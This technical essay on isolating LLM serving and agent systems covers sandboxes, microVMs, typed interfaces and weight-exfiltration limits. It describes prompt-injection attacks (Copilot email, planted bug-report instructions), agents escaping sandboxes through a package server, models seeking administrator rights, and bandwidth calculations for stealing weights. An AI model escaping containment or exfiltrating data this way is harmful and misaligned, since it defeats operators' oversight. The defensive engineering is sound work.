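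Published start-up times for containers vary widely. On Wang and Zheng's workstation, Docker took roughly 260 milliseconds to run a one-line command, about 44 times as long as Sandlock's 6 milliseconds. In *The True Cost of Containing* (2019), Young, Zhu and colleagues measured 1.014 seconds to create and destroy one Docker container. A survey, *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026), cites operations on the scale of milliseconds for an environment that was already built. These figures probably differ mainly because they measure different things. gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes most of the start-up time in its own tests to Docker rather than to the container.

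### gVisor's user-space kernel

gVisor, which Google developed, inserts a second kernel between the program and the host's. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary unprivileged process. It implements Linux's system calls itself, mostly in the memory-safe language Go. According to gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023), a contained program cannot make system calls to the host at all, because gVisor intercepts each one and passes it to the Sentry. In 2019 the Sentry offered programs 211 of Linux's 319 system calls and needed only 55 host calls to do so, as Young and colleagues found. An attacker therefore has to take over the Sentry first and then find a bug in the host kernel that those few calls can reach.

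In the 2019 version, the Sentry could not open files on the host. When the invoice program called openat, the Sentry had a helper process outside the sandbox, the Gofer, open invoices.csv and return a descriptor. The Sentry could then read the data itself. This was safe but very slow. Opening and closing a file took 518 microseconds, 216 times as long as the 2.4 microseconds it took in an ordinary container.

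gVisor's developers changed the route in 2023, as Ranjan (2023), in *Faster filesystem access with Directfs*, explains. The Gofer now gives the Sentry descriptors for the container's directories at the start, and the Sentry opens files relative to them without asking again. Looking up a file's properties became more than twice as fast, and realistic workloads took 12% less time. In exchange, the seccomp filter around the Sentry has to permit openat, although it refuses symbolic links and the kernel's own information files. Ranjan acknowledges that gVisor now depends less on its system-call filter and more on Linux's own filesystem isolation. Anyone who relies on the 2019 list of 55 calls is therefore relying on an outdated description of the boundary.

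gVisor's overhead depends almost entirely on what the program does. Arithmetic runs at full speed, because gVisor does not interfere with ordinary instructions. Interception adds about 800 nanoseconds to a system call that natively takes about 70, according to gVisor (2021). Young and colleagues found that importing Python modules from the host's files usually took two to four times as long as in an ordinary container, which matters for a tool that runs short Python programs. Keeping the modules in the Sentry's internal memory filesystem removed most of that delay. gVisor's designers aimed for about 15 megabytes of memory per sandbox. Creating and destroying a sandbox took about 0.1 seconds longer than for a normal Docker container.

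For agents, much of this overhead is small compared with the time the model takes. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports 2 to 5 extra milliseconds for each new network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. Sequential file reads were 20% to 40% slower.

gVisor sandboxes can still share files. Two that start from the same image may read the same copies in the host's page cache, and *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes how this exposes timing side channels between them.

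### MicroVMs

A virtual machine gives the program its own complete kernel, which the host treats as untrusted. The guest kernel manages its page tables as usual, but the processor's virtualization hardware translates guest physical addresses again, using tables that only the host controls. On Linux, KVM, part of the host kernel, manages this hardware. A separate host process, the virtual machine monitor, provides the guest's disk, network card and other devices.

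Most of the risk in ordinary virtual machines comes from the size of the monitor. QEMU, a widely used one, has more than 1.4 million lines of code and emulates more than 40 devices. Agache and colleagues replaced it with Firecracker, about 50,000 lines in the memory-safe language Rust. Firecracker emulates a disk, a network card, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. The invoice program's request now travels as follows:

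1. The program calls openat, and the guest kernel handles the call with its own filesystem code. If the data is already in the guest's page cache, the request ends there.
2. Otherwise, the guest kernel puts a request for numbered disk blocks into a queue in memory and notifies Firecracker.
3. Firecracker reads those blocks from a large file on the host that serves as the guest's disk.
4. The host kernel supplies the data from its page cache or the physical disk, and Firecracker copies it into the guest's memory.

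Firecracker gives the guest a block device instead of access to the host's filesystem, so a file name such as invoices.csv never reaches the host. Agache and colleagues chose this design for security, because filesystems are large and complicated, while Firecracker's block-device code is about 1,400 lines long.

An attacker who controls the guest kernel still needs a bug in KVM, which has about 120,000 lines, or in Firecracker to escape the virtual machine. An attacker who takes over Firecracker is still restricted by the mechanisms that containers use, which a launcher called the jailer has already applied. Firecracker's seccomp filter allows 24 system calls, with checks on their arguments, and 30 ioctls. The filter can be this short because the operator knows exactly what Firecracker does, regardless of what the customer's program needs.

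Firecracker boots a guest and starts running its application code in less than 125 milliseconds, and one host can create up to 150 guests per second. The monitor uses about 3 megabytes of memory per guest, compared with 131 for QEMU. The 3 megabytes don't include the guest's kernel and services, which can take far more. In the tests for *Nanvix* (2026), an operating system for running many small cloud functions, an application needed about ten times as much memory in a small Linux virtual machine as in a Nanvix one.

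Firecracker's weak points in 2020 were disk and network access. It managed about 13,000 small random reads per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, and its network throughput was about 15 gigabits per second, compared with 44 on the host. The developers expected to improve both, and had not found network speed to be a limitation in production.

Even 125 milliseconds to create a microVM was too slow for Lambda when a customer was waiting, so Amazon keeps some booted in advance. The average number it needs is the creation rate multiplied by the creation time, so creating 8 per second at 0.125 seconds each requires one. Copying a running guest is harder than copying a process because the host has to create new virtual processors and devices. Many platforms restore a saved snapshot instead, according to *Aquifer* (2026).

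The guests still share the physical processor, its caches and the host kernel beneath Firecracker. To limit side channels, Amazon turns off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs use one processor core at once, and avoids sharing files and identical memory pages between guests. Side channels are part of the decision about how to share processors.

### Full virtual machines and separate machines

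In a full virtual machine, the file request takes the same route through a larger monitor, such as QEMU. QEMU requires up to 270 different host system calls, more than ten times as many as Firecracker's jailer permits, but it supports many more kinds of hardware and can run guests that Firecracker cannot, such as unmodified Windows.

The guest accounts for much of a full virtual machine's start-up time, which people usually put in seconds. With the same stripped-down Linux kernel, QEMU took only about twice as long to boot as a Firecracker process that was already configured. Ubuntu's standard kernel added 900 milliseconds. An operator who needs QEMU to support a device can therefore avoid much of the delay by trimming the guest.

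Operators often let a virtual machine mount a host directory because it is convenient. The host's filesystem code then handles file names sent by the virtual machine, which gives up much of the protection that Firecracker gains from using numbered blocks.

All of these designs rely on a trusted host. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using processors that protect a virtual machine's memory from the host's operating system. It runs the agent in one protected virtual machine and its supervisor in another. If the agent asks to open invoices.csv, for example, the request goes through memory that only these two machines can read. The supervisor checks the request against the policy, logs it and performs it. As long as the processor, its firmware and the supervisor's machine work correctly, the agent cannot change the policy, even if it controls its own kernel and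 colludes with the host.

The prototype loses less than 15% in file performance, but its socket throughput falls by 51% to 70%. These measurements come from a development board that approximates the intended hardware, so production systems may differ. The host still decides when each machine runs, so covert channels remain possible.

A separate physical machine removes the shared kernel, memory and processor. The invoice program's request goes no further than that machine's own disk. The two machines still share the network, the management system and any administrator's password that works on both. This option requires a whole computer, which is excessive for a Python program that runs for two seconds but reasonable for an engine that already occupies four GPUs.

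### Isolation by programming language

A runtime or compiler can also keep programs apart without relying on page tables. WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that many languages can compile to. The runtime confines each WebAssembly module's memory accesses to the module's own block of memory. The module has no instruction for making a system call, so it can reach the operating system only through functions that the runtime supplies. To open invoices.csv, for example, it passes one of these functions the file's path and a reference to a directory that the operator has granted. The runtime checks that the path stays within that directory and then makes an ordinary system call to open the file.

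Starting a module adds little overhead because it requires no new kernel or process. But everything outside the module's memory stays shared, including the runtime's process, the host kernel and the processor's caches. A bug in the runtime's compiler could remove the separation entirely. Agache and colleagues also warn that running several customers' programs in one process makes it harder to resist attacks such as Spectre, which exploit how processors execute instructions ahead of time. They rejected language-based isolation for Lambda mainly because customers bring arbitrary Linux programs.

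Microsoft's Singularity applied the idea to a whole operating system. Its processes could share a single address space because the compiler had checked that no program could construct a pointer into another's data. They communicated through channels with typed contracts, so a program opened a file by sending a message to the process that managed the filesystem. A Singularity process could not load new code after it had started. That rule would suit a tool broker, which performs a fixed list of operations, much better than a sandbox for programs that a model writes at run time.

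A WebAssembly module inside the harness's process is not strictly a compartment, because it has no address space of its own. It is most useful as an additional layer, for example around an image decoder that already runs in a restricted process.

### What seL4's proof covers

Most of the mechanisms above depend on the Linux kernel, which nobody has proved correct. The seL4 microkernel, which is roughly ten thousand lines of C, has such a proof. Its developers specified mathematically what every system call should do, then used a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, to show that the C code never does anything the specification does not allow. The proof rules out errors such as buffer overflows and invalid pointers for every possible sequence of calls, which testing cannot do because it covers only some sequences.

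The developers also proved security properties of the specification. Programs on seL4 hold capabilities, unforgeable references that name a resource and grant permission to use it. If the initial capabilities separate two programs, neither can change the other's data, and under further conditions neither can read it. For some processors, another proof shows that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted.

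The proofs assume that the hardware behaves as documented and that the start-up code and a small amount of assembly language are correct. They do not rule out timing channels. They also apply only to particular processors and build options, so an operator has to check that the exact configuration has a proof. The proofs do not cover mistakes in the initial capabilities either. If the designer accidentally gives the harness access to the memory that holds the weights, a correct kernel will let the harness read them.

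An operator can run Linux as a guest on seL4, but seL4's proof does not cover the guest. A bug in that Linux kernel can expose everything in the same guest, including both customers' files if their harnesses share it. seL4 can only keep the damage from reaching other guests, and only if the monitor between them does not hold more capabilities than it needs.

GPU drivers are a harder case because they are large and unverified, and they control a device that can read and write main memory without going through the processor's page tables. The separation then depends on additional hardware that limits which memory the device can reach, and on whoever configures that hardware. A serving system on seL4 would therefore have a verified kernel beneath an unverified engine and driver. The proof is much more useful for a key service or a tool broker, because those programs are small and need no GPU,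 but few operators will want to rebuild them for another operating system.

### The strongest boundary or one that people will use

In a talk on July 1, 2026, summarised by the technology news site The Stack, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj argued for microVMs. In his comparison, a plain process is fastest but exposes the host kernel directly. A container hides the rest of the machine, but a successful kernel exploit still reaches it. With gVisor, an attacker has to compromise the Sentry and then the host, which is harder. In a microVM, an agent can become administrator and take over the guest kernel without controlling the physical machine. To escape, it would have to attack the hypervisor interface, the monitor or its emulated devices, which Bhardwaj did not claim was impossible. He insisted that security should come before speed, because models may try to gain administrator rights simply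 to complete a task.

In the attack on Hugging Face later that month, OpenAI's agents got out through an unknown vulnerability in an internal server for software packages, which OpenAI says it had deliberately let the sandboxes use. The incident doesn't refute Bhardwaj, but it supports him only slightly. Because the agents found an easier way out, it shows little about how well the virtual machines would have withstood them.

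There is not much comparative evidence elsewhere. After surveying 39 papers, Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation designs and permission schemes against one another on a shared benchmark. The argument for microVMs therefore rests mostly on the smaller interface, as Bhardwaj's did. It is a good argument, but it does not give an operator a number for how much safer a microVM is. (Measured escape rates come up under testing.)

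The opposing case concerns developers' own computers, where the usual alternative to a light sandbox is probably no sandbox. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) were running their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped, and 35 (51.5%) had never done so. Prasakis recruited them through his own network and university and treats the results as anecdotal. But about a third worked in security, so developers in general may well use sandboxes less.

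Wang and Zheng think that start-up time is part of the problem, because an agent may run dozens of short commands per minute. At 30 commands per minute, starting a fresh Docker container for each would take about 8 seconds of every minute, while Sandlock would take less than 0.2. Start-up time matters less if one sandbox lasts for a whole task. According to *Tide* (2026), hosted agent platforms typically do this and give each agent a microVM, so the agent waits only once for it to boot. However, one bad command can then affect all later ones.

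The survey results suggest that inconvenience is a bigger problem than speed. Among the 33 current and former users, the most common complaints were network access and setting up the environment from scratch (8 each), followed by sharing files with the host (7). Of the people who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered one, so a faster or more convenient product will not reach them unless it is on by default.

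Prasakis kept the boundary intact. SideKernel is a microVM for Macs that forwards network ports automatically, saves the user's set-up and keeps the agent's login credentials in a proxy outside the guest. It also mounts the current folder without the user's confirmation, so an agent can read, change or destroy everything in it. This convenience reduces protection for the project's files, but not for the host's kernel. For unfamiliar code, SideKernel is probably a better choice than Sandlock. Either is a large improvement over running the agent with full access.

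### Deciding for each compartment

The choice depends mainly on who determines what the contained program does. If the operator wrote the program and it will run unchanged, a strict filter leaves an attacker few options. If the code comes from a customer, a downloaded file or a model, it should run on its own kernel. The figures below come from different machines and years, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

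| Mechanism | Still shared with the host | Start-up | Extra memory | Choose it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The whole kernel | About 5 ms | Little | Small, fixed programs; laptops where the alternative is no sandbox |
| Container | The whole kernel | About 260 ms with Docker | Little | Packaging and resource limits among programs that trust one another |
| gVisor | The kernel, behind the Sentry; files from common images | About 0.1 s more than a container | About 15 MB | Untrusted code on servers without good hardware virtualisation |
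| MicroVM | KVM, a small monitor, the processor | About 125 ms | About 3 MB, plus the guest's kernel | Hostile code and several customers on one machine |
| Full virtual machine | KVM, a large monitor, the processor | Often seconds | About 131 MB, plus the guest's system | Special devices; guests other than Linux |
| Separate machine | Network and management systems | A full boot | A whole computer | Assets worth more than the computer |
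| WebAssembly | The runtime's process and the whole kernel | No boot | The module's own memory | Small functions inside another boundary |

The running example needs two machines. The four-GPU server runs only the engine, and an ordinary server runs everything else.

| Compartment | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Front process, one per connection | Restricted process in a gateway microVM |
| Key service | Restricted process in the same microVM |
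| Model importer | MicroVM without a network, deleted after each import |
| Engine: core and four workers | Separate machine, with restricted processes on it |
| Harness, one per customer | One microVM each |
| Tool broker, one per customer | One microVM each, apart from the harness |
| Tool sandbox, one per task | New microVM from a small pool, without a network |

The front processes and the key service share the gateway's guest kernel because the key service passes them open connections as file descriptors, which Linux can transfer only between processes on the same kernel. An outside attacker who exploits both the request parser and this kernel could therefore steal the server's private key. An operator who finds this risk unacceptable can move signing to another microVM, so that the key service handles only connections.

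The importer writes its arrays of numbers to a virtual disk. The operator should read this disk as raw bytes instead of mounting it, because mounting would make a trusted kernel parse a filesystem that hostile code may have prepared.

On many hosted platforms, the harness and the programs that the model writes run in the same microVM, as *Tide* describes. The example separates them because a program that took over a shared guest could read the customer's whole conversation and send its own requests to the tool broker. The separation takes relatively little memory. With 256 megabytes for each guest and 3 for each monitor, one customer's harness and broker need 518 megabytes. A thousand such customers would need 518 gigabytes, which is within the terabyte that Agache and colleagues give as the upper end for a commodity server in 2020. With QEMU as the monitor, they would need 774 gigabytes.

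These microVMs need a server that gives the operator direct access to hardware virtualisation. Amazon runs Lambda on such servers. An operator who can only rent ordinary virtual machines would have to run the microVMs inside them, which may be slow or unavailable. In that case, gVisor is the better choice for the harnesses and tool sandboxes, because its current interception method does not need hardware virtualisation.

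The engine cannot run in Firecracker as Agache and colleagues describe it, because they deliberately removed GPU support. A full virtual machine with direct access to the GPUs would work, but it would leave the weights on the same host as the programs that the model writes. Putting the engine on its own machine avoids this and requires one additional ordinary server. The network between the two machines would not be a bottleneck, because the limit of 1,000 tokens per second at 17 bits each is 17 kilobits per second.

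## Designing the typed interface

The mechanisms above keep a harness out of the engine's memory and a tool sandbox out of the harness's files, but they don't determine which operations one compartment may request from another. The designer determines that by writing the interface, which lists the operations allowed across each boundary. A broker that sends any email a harness requests is dangerous no matter how well its microVM works.

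Designers usually aim for a narrow interface, which can mean one with few operations or one whose messages carry few bits. Having few operations leaves an attacker less code to probe, while having few bits limits the stolen data or instructions that a message can carry. An interface can have either property without the other. A harness whose only operation passes any text to a command interpreter permits almost everything. Firecracker's virtual disk accepts only a handful of request types but moves gigabytes through them. A broker that answered two hundred different yes-or-no questions would reveal at most one bit per answer, but it would need two hundred correctly written handlers.

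An interface is typed if every argument and result has a declared type and size, and the receiver can check a message against the declaration before any other code uses the message. For example, a receiver can check "an integer from 0 to 127,999" with a comparison or two, but it can't check "a Python program that does no harm", because no procedure can decide that for every program.

Developers usually write the declarations in an interface definition language. A generator then produces the sender's code, which lays out values as bytes, and the receiver's code, which checks the bytes and unpacks them. Eight of the eleven browser-kernel flaws in Barth and colleagues' count came from badly checked values. Generated code checks every field, but only against what the designer declared. If the declaration allows any 32-bit integer as the width of an image, the generated code will accept a width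 of two billion.

### Callers, checks and handles

An interface must also specify who may call it and how one program passes another a handle, a reference to something like an open file. Five existing systems do this differently. Mach is a microkernel from the 1980s whose message queues, called ports, are still part of Apple's operating systems. seL4's equivalent of a port is called an endpoint. Mojo connects Chromium's processes. Protocol Buffers is Google's widely used format for structured messages, and WebAssembly components are modules with declared imports and exports.

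| System | Who may call | What gets checked before the receiver's own code runs | How a handle passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach ports | A program with a send right to the port | The kernel checks the right; generated code checks the message's number and size | The kernel transfers the right and gives the receiver its own name for it |
| seL4 endpoints | A program whose capability for the endpoint includes sending | The kernel checks the capability and limits the length; it does not interpret the contents | The kernel copies a capability, if the sender also has the right to grant |
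| Mojo | Whoever holds the other end of the message pipe | Generated code checks sizes, required fields and enumerated choices | Pipe ends, files and shared memory are declared types and travel with the message |
| Protocol Buffers | The format leaves this to the network connection | The parser checks the encoding and the fields' types, but not their ranges | It cannot; a message carries only data |
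| WebAssembly components | A component that the host has linked to the function | The runtime checks text encodings, enumerated choices and handles | The runtime transfers or lends an entry in a table that it keeps |

In every system except Protocol Buffers, a handle is a capability. A program can't create one by guessing a number, because the number has meaning only in a table that the kernel or runtime keeps for that program. With Protocol Buffers, anyone who can send a message can write "customer 2" in a field, so the receiver must verify that claim separately.

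seL4 has a convenient way to identify callers. Whoever hands out a capability for an endpoint can mark it with a number, called a badge, and the kernel delivers this number with every message. If the accounting firm's harness has badge 1 and the clinic's has badge 2, an intruder in one harness can't pose as the other.

Kernel-enforced handles work only within a single machine. In the running example, the engine is on its own server, so neither harness can hold a kernel capability for it. The operator instead has to give each harness a separate authenticated connection. The engine should then identify the customer by the connection, never by a field in the message.

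The designer also has to decide how the harness responds to an invalid message. Chromium's browser process can kill a renderer that sends a message no correct renderer would send, and OpenSSH's monitor shuts down after a request out of turn. A harness should treat the engine the same way. If the highest valid token ID is 127,999 and the engine sends 128,000, either the engine has a bug or somebody has taken it over, and there is no good reason to continue.

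### Formats that run code when read

Messages in some formats cannot be checked before use, because decoding them can run code. Python's pickle format, the best-known example, stores an object as instructions for a small interpreter in the standard library, and those instructions can include calls to functions that the sender names. Any such calls can run during decoding, before the receiver has a value to inspect.

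In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security noticed that Meta's Llama Stack, software for serving its models, unpickled data from unauthenticated network connections. It used a function in the ZeroMQ messaging library that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. The researchers then found nearly the same code in the inference engines vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and the Modular Max Server. The developers had copied from one another. SGLang's vulnerable file, for example, began with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo called the pattern ShadowMQ.

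Meta patched its flaw in October 2024. NVIDIA and vLLM responded in May 2025, and Modular in June. The Hacker News (2025) reported Oligo's account that November. When Oligo published it, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable. The Hacker News lists two severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10, so an operator could not have judged from a score alone how urgently to act.

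Oligo demonstrated the takeover of two engines and found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. That count is a poor estimate of how many engines an attacker could have taken over, because Oligo identified the connections by ZeroMQ's opening handshake, which plenty of unrelated software also sends. Oligo also sells a product that detects such attacks. The copying is better supported, since anyone can compare the files.

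The fix is to use a format that can only represent data. Meta switched to JSON and Modular to msgpack, a compact binary format with similar contents. Both hold numbers, text, lists and tables, and reading them doesn't call functions chosen by the sender. NVIDIA instead added an HMAC, a code that the sender computes from the message and a shared secret key. Receivers can then reject messages from anyone without the key, but the HMAC only establishes who sent a message. If the message is still a pickle, an intruder in one worker that holds the key can run code in every process that accepts that worker's messages, which is what a boundary between compartments is meant to prevent.

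The same fix works for model files. A safetensors file, for example, has a JSON header that lists each array's name, type, shape and position, followed by the raw numbers. The importer still has to check those positions against the file's actual length, because a data-only file can contain false sizes.

### The confused deputy

A correctly typed request can also cause its receiver to misuse a permission. Norm Hardy described the classic case in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. A company offered its customers a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler collected usage statistics, so the administrators had given it permission to write in the system's own directory, which also held the billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging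 output overwrote the billing records.

Each check had worked. The compiler acted with its own authority for the statistics and on a customer's behalf for the debugging output, but a file name doesn't show whose authority applies to it. A list of forbidden names in the compiler would have protected only the files somebody remembered to list.

Hardy's solution was to pass capabilities instead of names. The customer opens the output file with their own rights and passes the open reference to the compiler. A customer who isn't allowed to open the billing file has no reference to pass. The compiler keeps a separate capability for its statistics, and it can't confuse the two because each write specifies which one to use.

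A shared tool broker would make the same mistake easy. If one broker held both customers' access tokens and took a mailbox name as an argument, the clinic's harness could pass the name of the accounting firm's mailbox. The running example avoids this with one broker per customer.

The sentence in the spreadsheet is harder to deal with. A similar attack succeeded against Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. According to a post on the personal blog tianpan.co (2026), Copilot read hidden instructions in a malicious email while summarising the victim's mail, then put private information into a link that a Microsoft service fetched. The victim did not click anything. The post calls this a confused deputy, which seems right, but Hardy's repair doesn't transfer completely because it relied on the compiler being able to keep two references apart. A model receives the user's request and the stranger's sentence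 in one sequence of tokens and has no reliable way to attach a different authority to each.

The software around the model therefore has to keep them apart. For each task, the harness can give the broker only the capabilities the user chose, such as access to a particular spreadsheet and recipient, just as Chromium's file chooser treats a selection as permission. These capabilities should also expire. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a design that issues a token for each subtask and revokes it when the subtask closes, so that permission to send one email does not last for the rest of the day.

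### Memory that changes after the check

Compartments that exchange large amounts of data often share a block of memory instead of copying messages through the kernel. This is fast, but it lets the sender change a message while the receiver is reading it. Suppose a message begins with its length. The receiver reads the length, confirms that the message fits into its buffer, and reads the length again to copy the contents. If the sender raises the length above the buffer's size between the two reads, the receiver writes past the end of its buffer even though the check passed. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

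The fix is to copy the message into private memory, then check and use only the copy. The programmer has to make sure that an optimising compiler does not undo this, because it may assume that nothing else changes the memory and read the original twice. For data too large to copy, Linux can seal a block of memory so that no process can write to it. The receiver confirms the seal before reading the contents.

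The same race occurs whenever a person or program approves something that can change before it takes effect. One of Rashidi's examples is a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project when a developer opened it, before the developer had confirmed in a dialog that they trusted it.

*L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents that extend themselves, applies the private-copy rule to approvals. No party may both write a program and run it. Each approval identifies a program's exact bytes by a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. The runner receives the program by that digest and can't alter it. In the running example, the harness could approve the Python program that adds up the invoices and pass its digest to the sandbox, which would then reject anything else, including a file with the same name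 and one extra line.

### Valid text and harmful instructions

None of these repairs checks the meaning of a text. Suppose the broker has an operation that takes an email address and a text of up to 10,000 characters. "Please find the invoices attached" is valid text whether the user or a stranger asked for the message. The same problem affects incoming text, since any spreadsheet cell is a valid string, including the one that contains the instruction.

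Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, which developers solved by sending commands and data separately. Language models don't offer that separation. When an agent reads a document, the text enters the model's context with the same authority as the user's instruction, as *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) explains.

One response is to split the agent in two, much as Provos and colleagues split OpenSSH. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, in which a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text, and a privileged model that never sees that text chooses the actions. The quarantined model can store a result in a variable. The privileged model can't read the variable's contents, but ordinary software can later insert them into an email, for example. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent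 Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a related design, in which the trusted and untrusted agents also hold different access tokens and each untrusted agent starts with an empty context.

This is too strict for many tasks. An agent that has to fix a bug without knowing anything in the bug report can only guess. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the quarantined model pass on four types of data: integers, floating-point numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list that the developer wrote. The model may combine these into records and arrays, but it can't pass on free text.

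The experiments used three agents, each in an ordinary and a restricted version. A shopping agent had to find a product, but one customer review contained an instruction to go elsewhere. In the restricted version, the quarantined model turned each review into two scores, for support and relevance, and the privileged model received only the medians and the number of reviews. A scheduling agent negotiated meetings by email with a correspondent who tried to obtain the user's calendar. In its restricted version, the quarantined model passed on a list of proposed time slots. A bug-fixing agent worked on 180 real bugs, and every bug report ended with an instruction to create an unrelated file.

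| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, restricted | Attacks that worked, ordinary | Attacks that worked, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction did not measurably reduce the performance of the shopping and scheduling agents. The bug-fixing agent solved 81 bugs instead of 123, about a third fewer. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of natural-language detail in real bug reports, and note that the restricted agent's 45% success rate is close to the 48% that Claude Sonnet 3.7 achieved without any defence. That comparison uses a somewhat different set of bugs. It also means that a developer who adopted the restriction would give up most of a newer model's gains.

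The zeros in the last column are weak evidence by themselves, because each experiment used a single prepared attack. The argument from the design is much stronger, because rewording an attack can't help if no text from the attacker reaches the privileged model. That argument depends on the designer having found all the untrusted text. The privileged shopping agent still read the rest of each product page, and on a real site the sellers write those pages.

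In the bug-fixing design, a typed handoff carries far less information than a free-text report could. The quarantined model chooses one of 52 bug categories and one of three difficulty levels, then lists regions of code by file number, first line, last line and one of eight roles. In a project with 1,024 files of up to 4,096 lines, a region takes at most 10 + 12 + 12 + 3 = 37 bits, and a handoff with five regions takes about 192 bits. A 500-token free-text report could carry about 8,500 bits.

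These figures assume enforced ranges. A bare integer type does not enforce them, so a long enough integer could encode any text. Jacob and colleagues argue that a number can't convey a command, and a model that receives encoded text in a field called "start_line" probably won't decode and obey it. Still, limiting the range has no downside and removes the need to rely on that argument.

Restricted types don't stop an attacker from supplying false information. A malicious bug report can steer the agent to the wrong file, and a seller with enough fake reviews can shift the median. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they needed considerable testing to find a workable handoff for the bug-fixing agent. According to *Twin Agent* (2026), designs in which the privileged model plans everything before it sees any untrusted result are poorly suited to long tasks such as software engineering,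 because the agent has to keep revising its plan in response to what it finds.

### The looser typing of the Model Context Protocol

Most agents connect to their tools in a far less restrictive way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets one tool server work with many assistants. Client and server exchange requests and replies as JSON, and each tool declares a schema for its arguments, so software can reject a call with a missing field or a number where text belongs. The server supplies each tool's description and its results, which are typically text. The model reads both, so whoever runs an MCP server writes part of the model's prompt.

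Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) conclude in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that checking inputs can't stop an attack in which syntactically valid input contains malicious instructions. They also found that the protocol's June 2025 revision described how to communicate but didn't enforce authentication or access control. The protocol had supported authorisation only since March 2025, and that support remained optional. Researchers at Knostic found more than 1,800 servers on the public internet that did not require authentication. An unofficial server for the mail service Postmark secretly copied every email to an attacker, even though each call could have passed a schema check.

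Errico and colleagues work for companies that sell security or MCP products, and such companies sell the kind of central gateway they recommend. Their account of the protocol doesn't depend on that commercial interest. The protocol's looseness also has a purpose. It lets a developer add a tool to an assistant without changing the harness, which would be impossible if every result had to fit a type already defined in the harness.

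An operator can use MCP and keep a typed boundary by putting the MCP client inside the tool broker. The broker offers the harness a fixed list of operations with descriptions the operator wrote, and converts each server's reply into a declared type. This requires work for every tool, and some tools, such as web search, return nothing useful except text.

### An interface for the running example

The invoice task needs three operations, which the designer could declare as follows in a simple notation.

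```
Token   = integer from 0 to 127,999
Contact = one of 8 recipients the customer has approved
Cents   = integer from 0 to 99,999,999

engine.generate(prompt: up to 100,000 Tokens)   -> up to 1,000 Tokens
sandbox.run(program: digest, input: read-only file) -> Cents
broker.send_total(to: Contact, amount: Cents)   -> "sent" or "refused"
```

The capacity of a message is log₂ *N* bits, where *N* is the number of different values the receiver would accept. A choice among eight contacts carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An amount has 100 million possible values and carries 26.6 bits, so a call to `send_total`, which takes both, carries at most 29.6 bits.

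The sentence in the spreadsheet can still influence the model under this interface. It can make the harness send a wrong total, or send the right one to the wrong approved contact. It can't make the harness attach the invoices, because the operation has no field that could hold them. Even if one of the approved contacts were the attacker, encoding 50 kilobytes of invoices in the amounts would take about 15,000 emails, and the broker could limit emails to ten a day. The drawback for the customer is that the assistant can't write letters. That seems acceptable for a service whose job is to report totals, and a general-purpose assistant could instead ask the user to approve each free-text message.

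For the engine's reply, the number of possible messages is *N* = 1 + *V* + *V*² + … + *V*ⁿ, where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *n* is the maximum reply length in tokens. The last term dominates the sum, so the capacity is almost exactly *n* log₂ *V* bits. With *V* = 128,000 and *n* = 1,000, it is 1,000 × 16.97, or about 17,000 bits.

The weights take up 140 GB, or 1.12 × 10¹² bits. At 17,000 bits per reply, sending them out would take about 66 million replies. This would take the two years estimated earlier at one reply per second, or 76 days if the operator allows ten per second. An engine that could answer only with one of eight choices, ten times per second, would need nearly 1,200 years.

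The calculation starts after a successful break-in. In an intact engine, the sampling code picks the tokens, and nobody can use them to spell out the weights. The 76 days therefore measure how long the operator has to notice an intruder who already controls the engine, and they say nothing about how likely the break-in is. They also rest on these assumptions:

- An accomplice receives every reply. If the accomplice is the clinic and the clinic gets half the traffic, the theft takes twice as long.
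- The harnesses are intact, reject invalid tokens and enforce the rate.
- The attacker wants an exact copy. A version at 4 bits per parameter is 35 GB and would be out in 19 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) makes the general point that thieves can compress weights before sending them, so operators should not calculate with the size on disk.
- The replies don't have to look like normal text. If they do, each token carries less than 17 bits, because ordinary language is fairly predictable. At 2 bits per token, the theft would take about 650 days.
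- No other path exists, such as a timing leak.

These limits give small secrets almost no protection. A 128-bit encryption key fits into eight tokens, and even the engine with eight possible answers would leak it in 43 replies.

### Limits on how fast weights can leave

Large developers can apply the same arithmetic to whole data centres. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed that they cap the total data their inference servers can upload. A simple device on the connection to the outside could enforce the cap even if attackers had completely compromised the servers. The cap has to cover all servers together. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues consider an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each, which could be over before anyone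 reacts.

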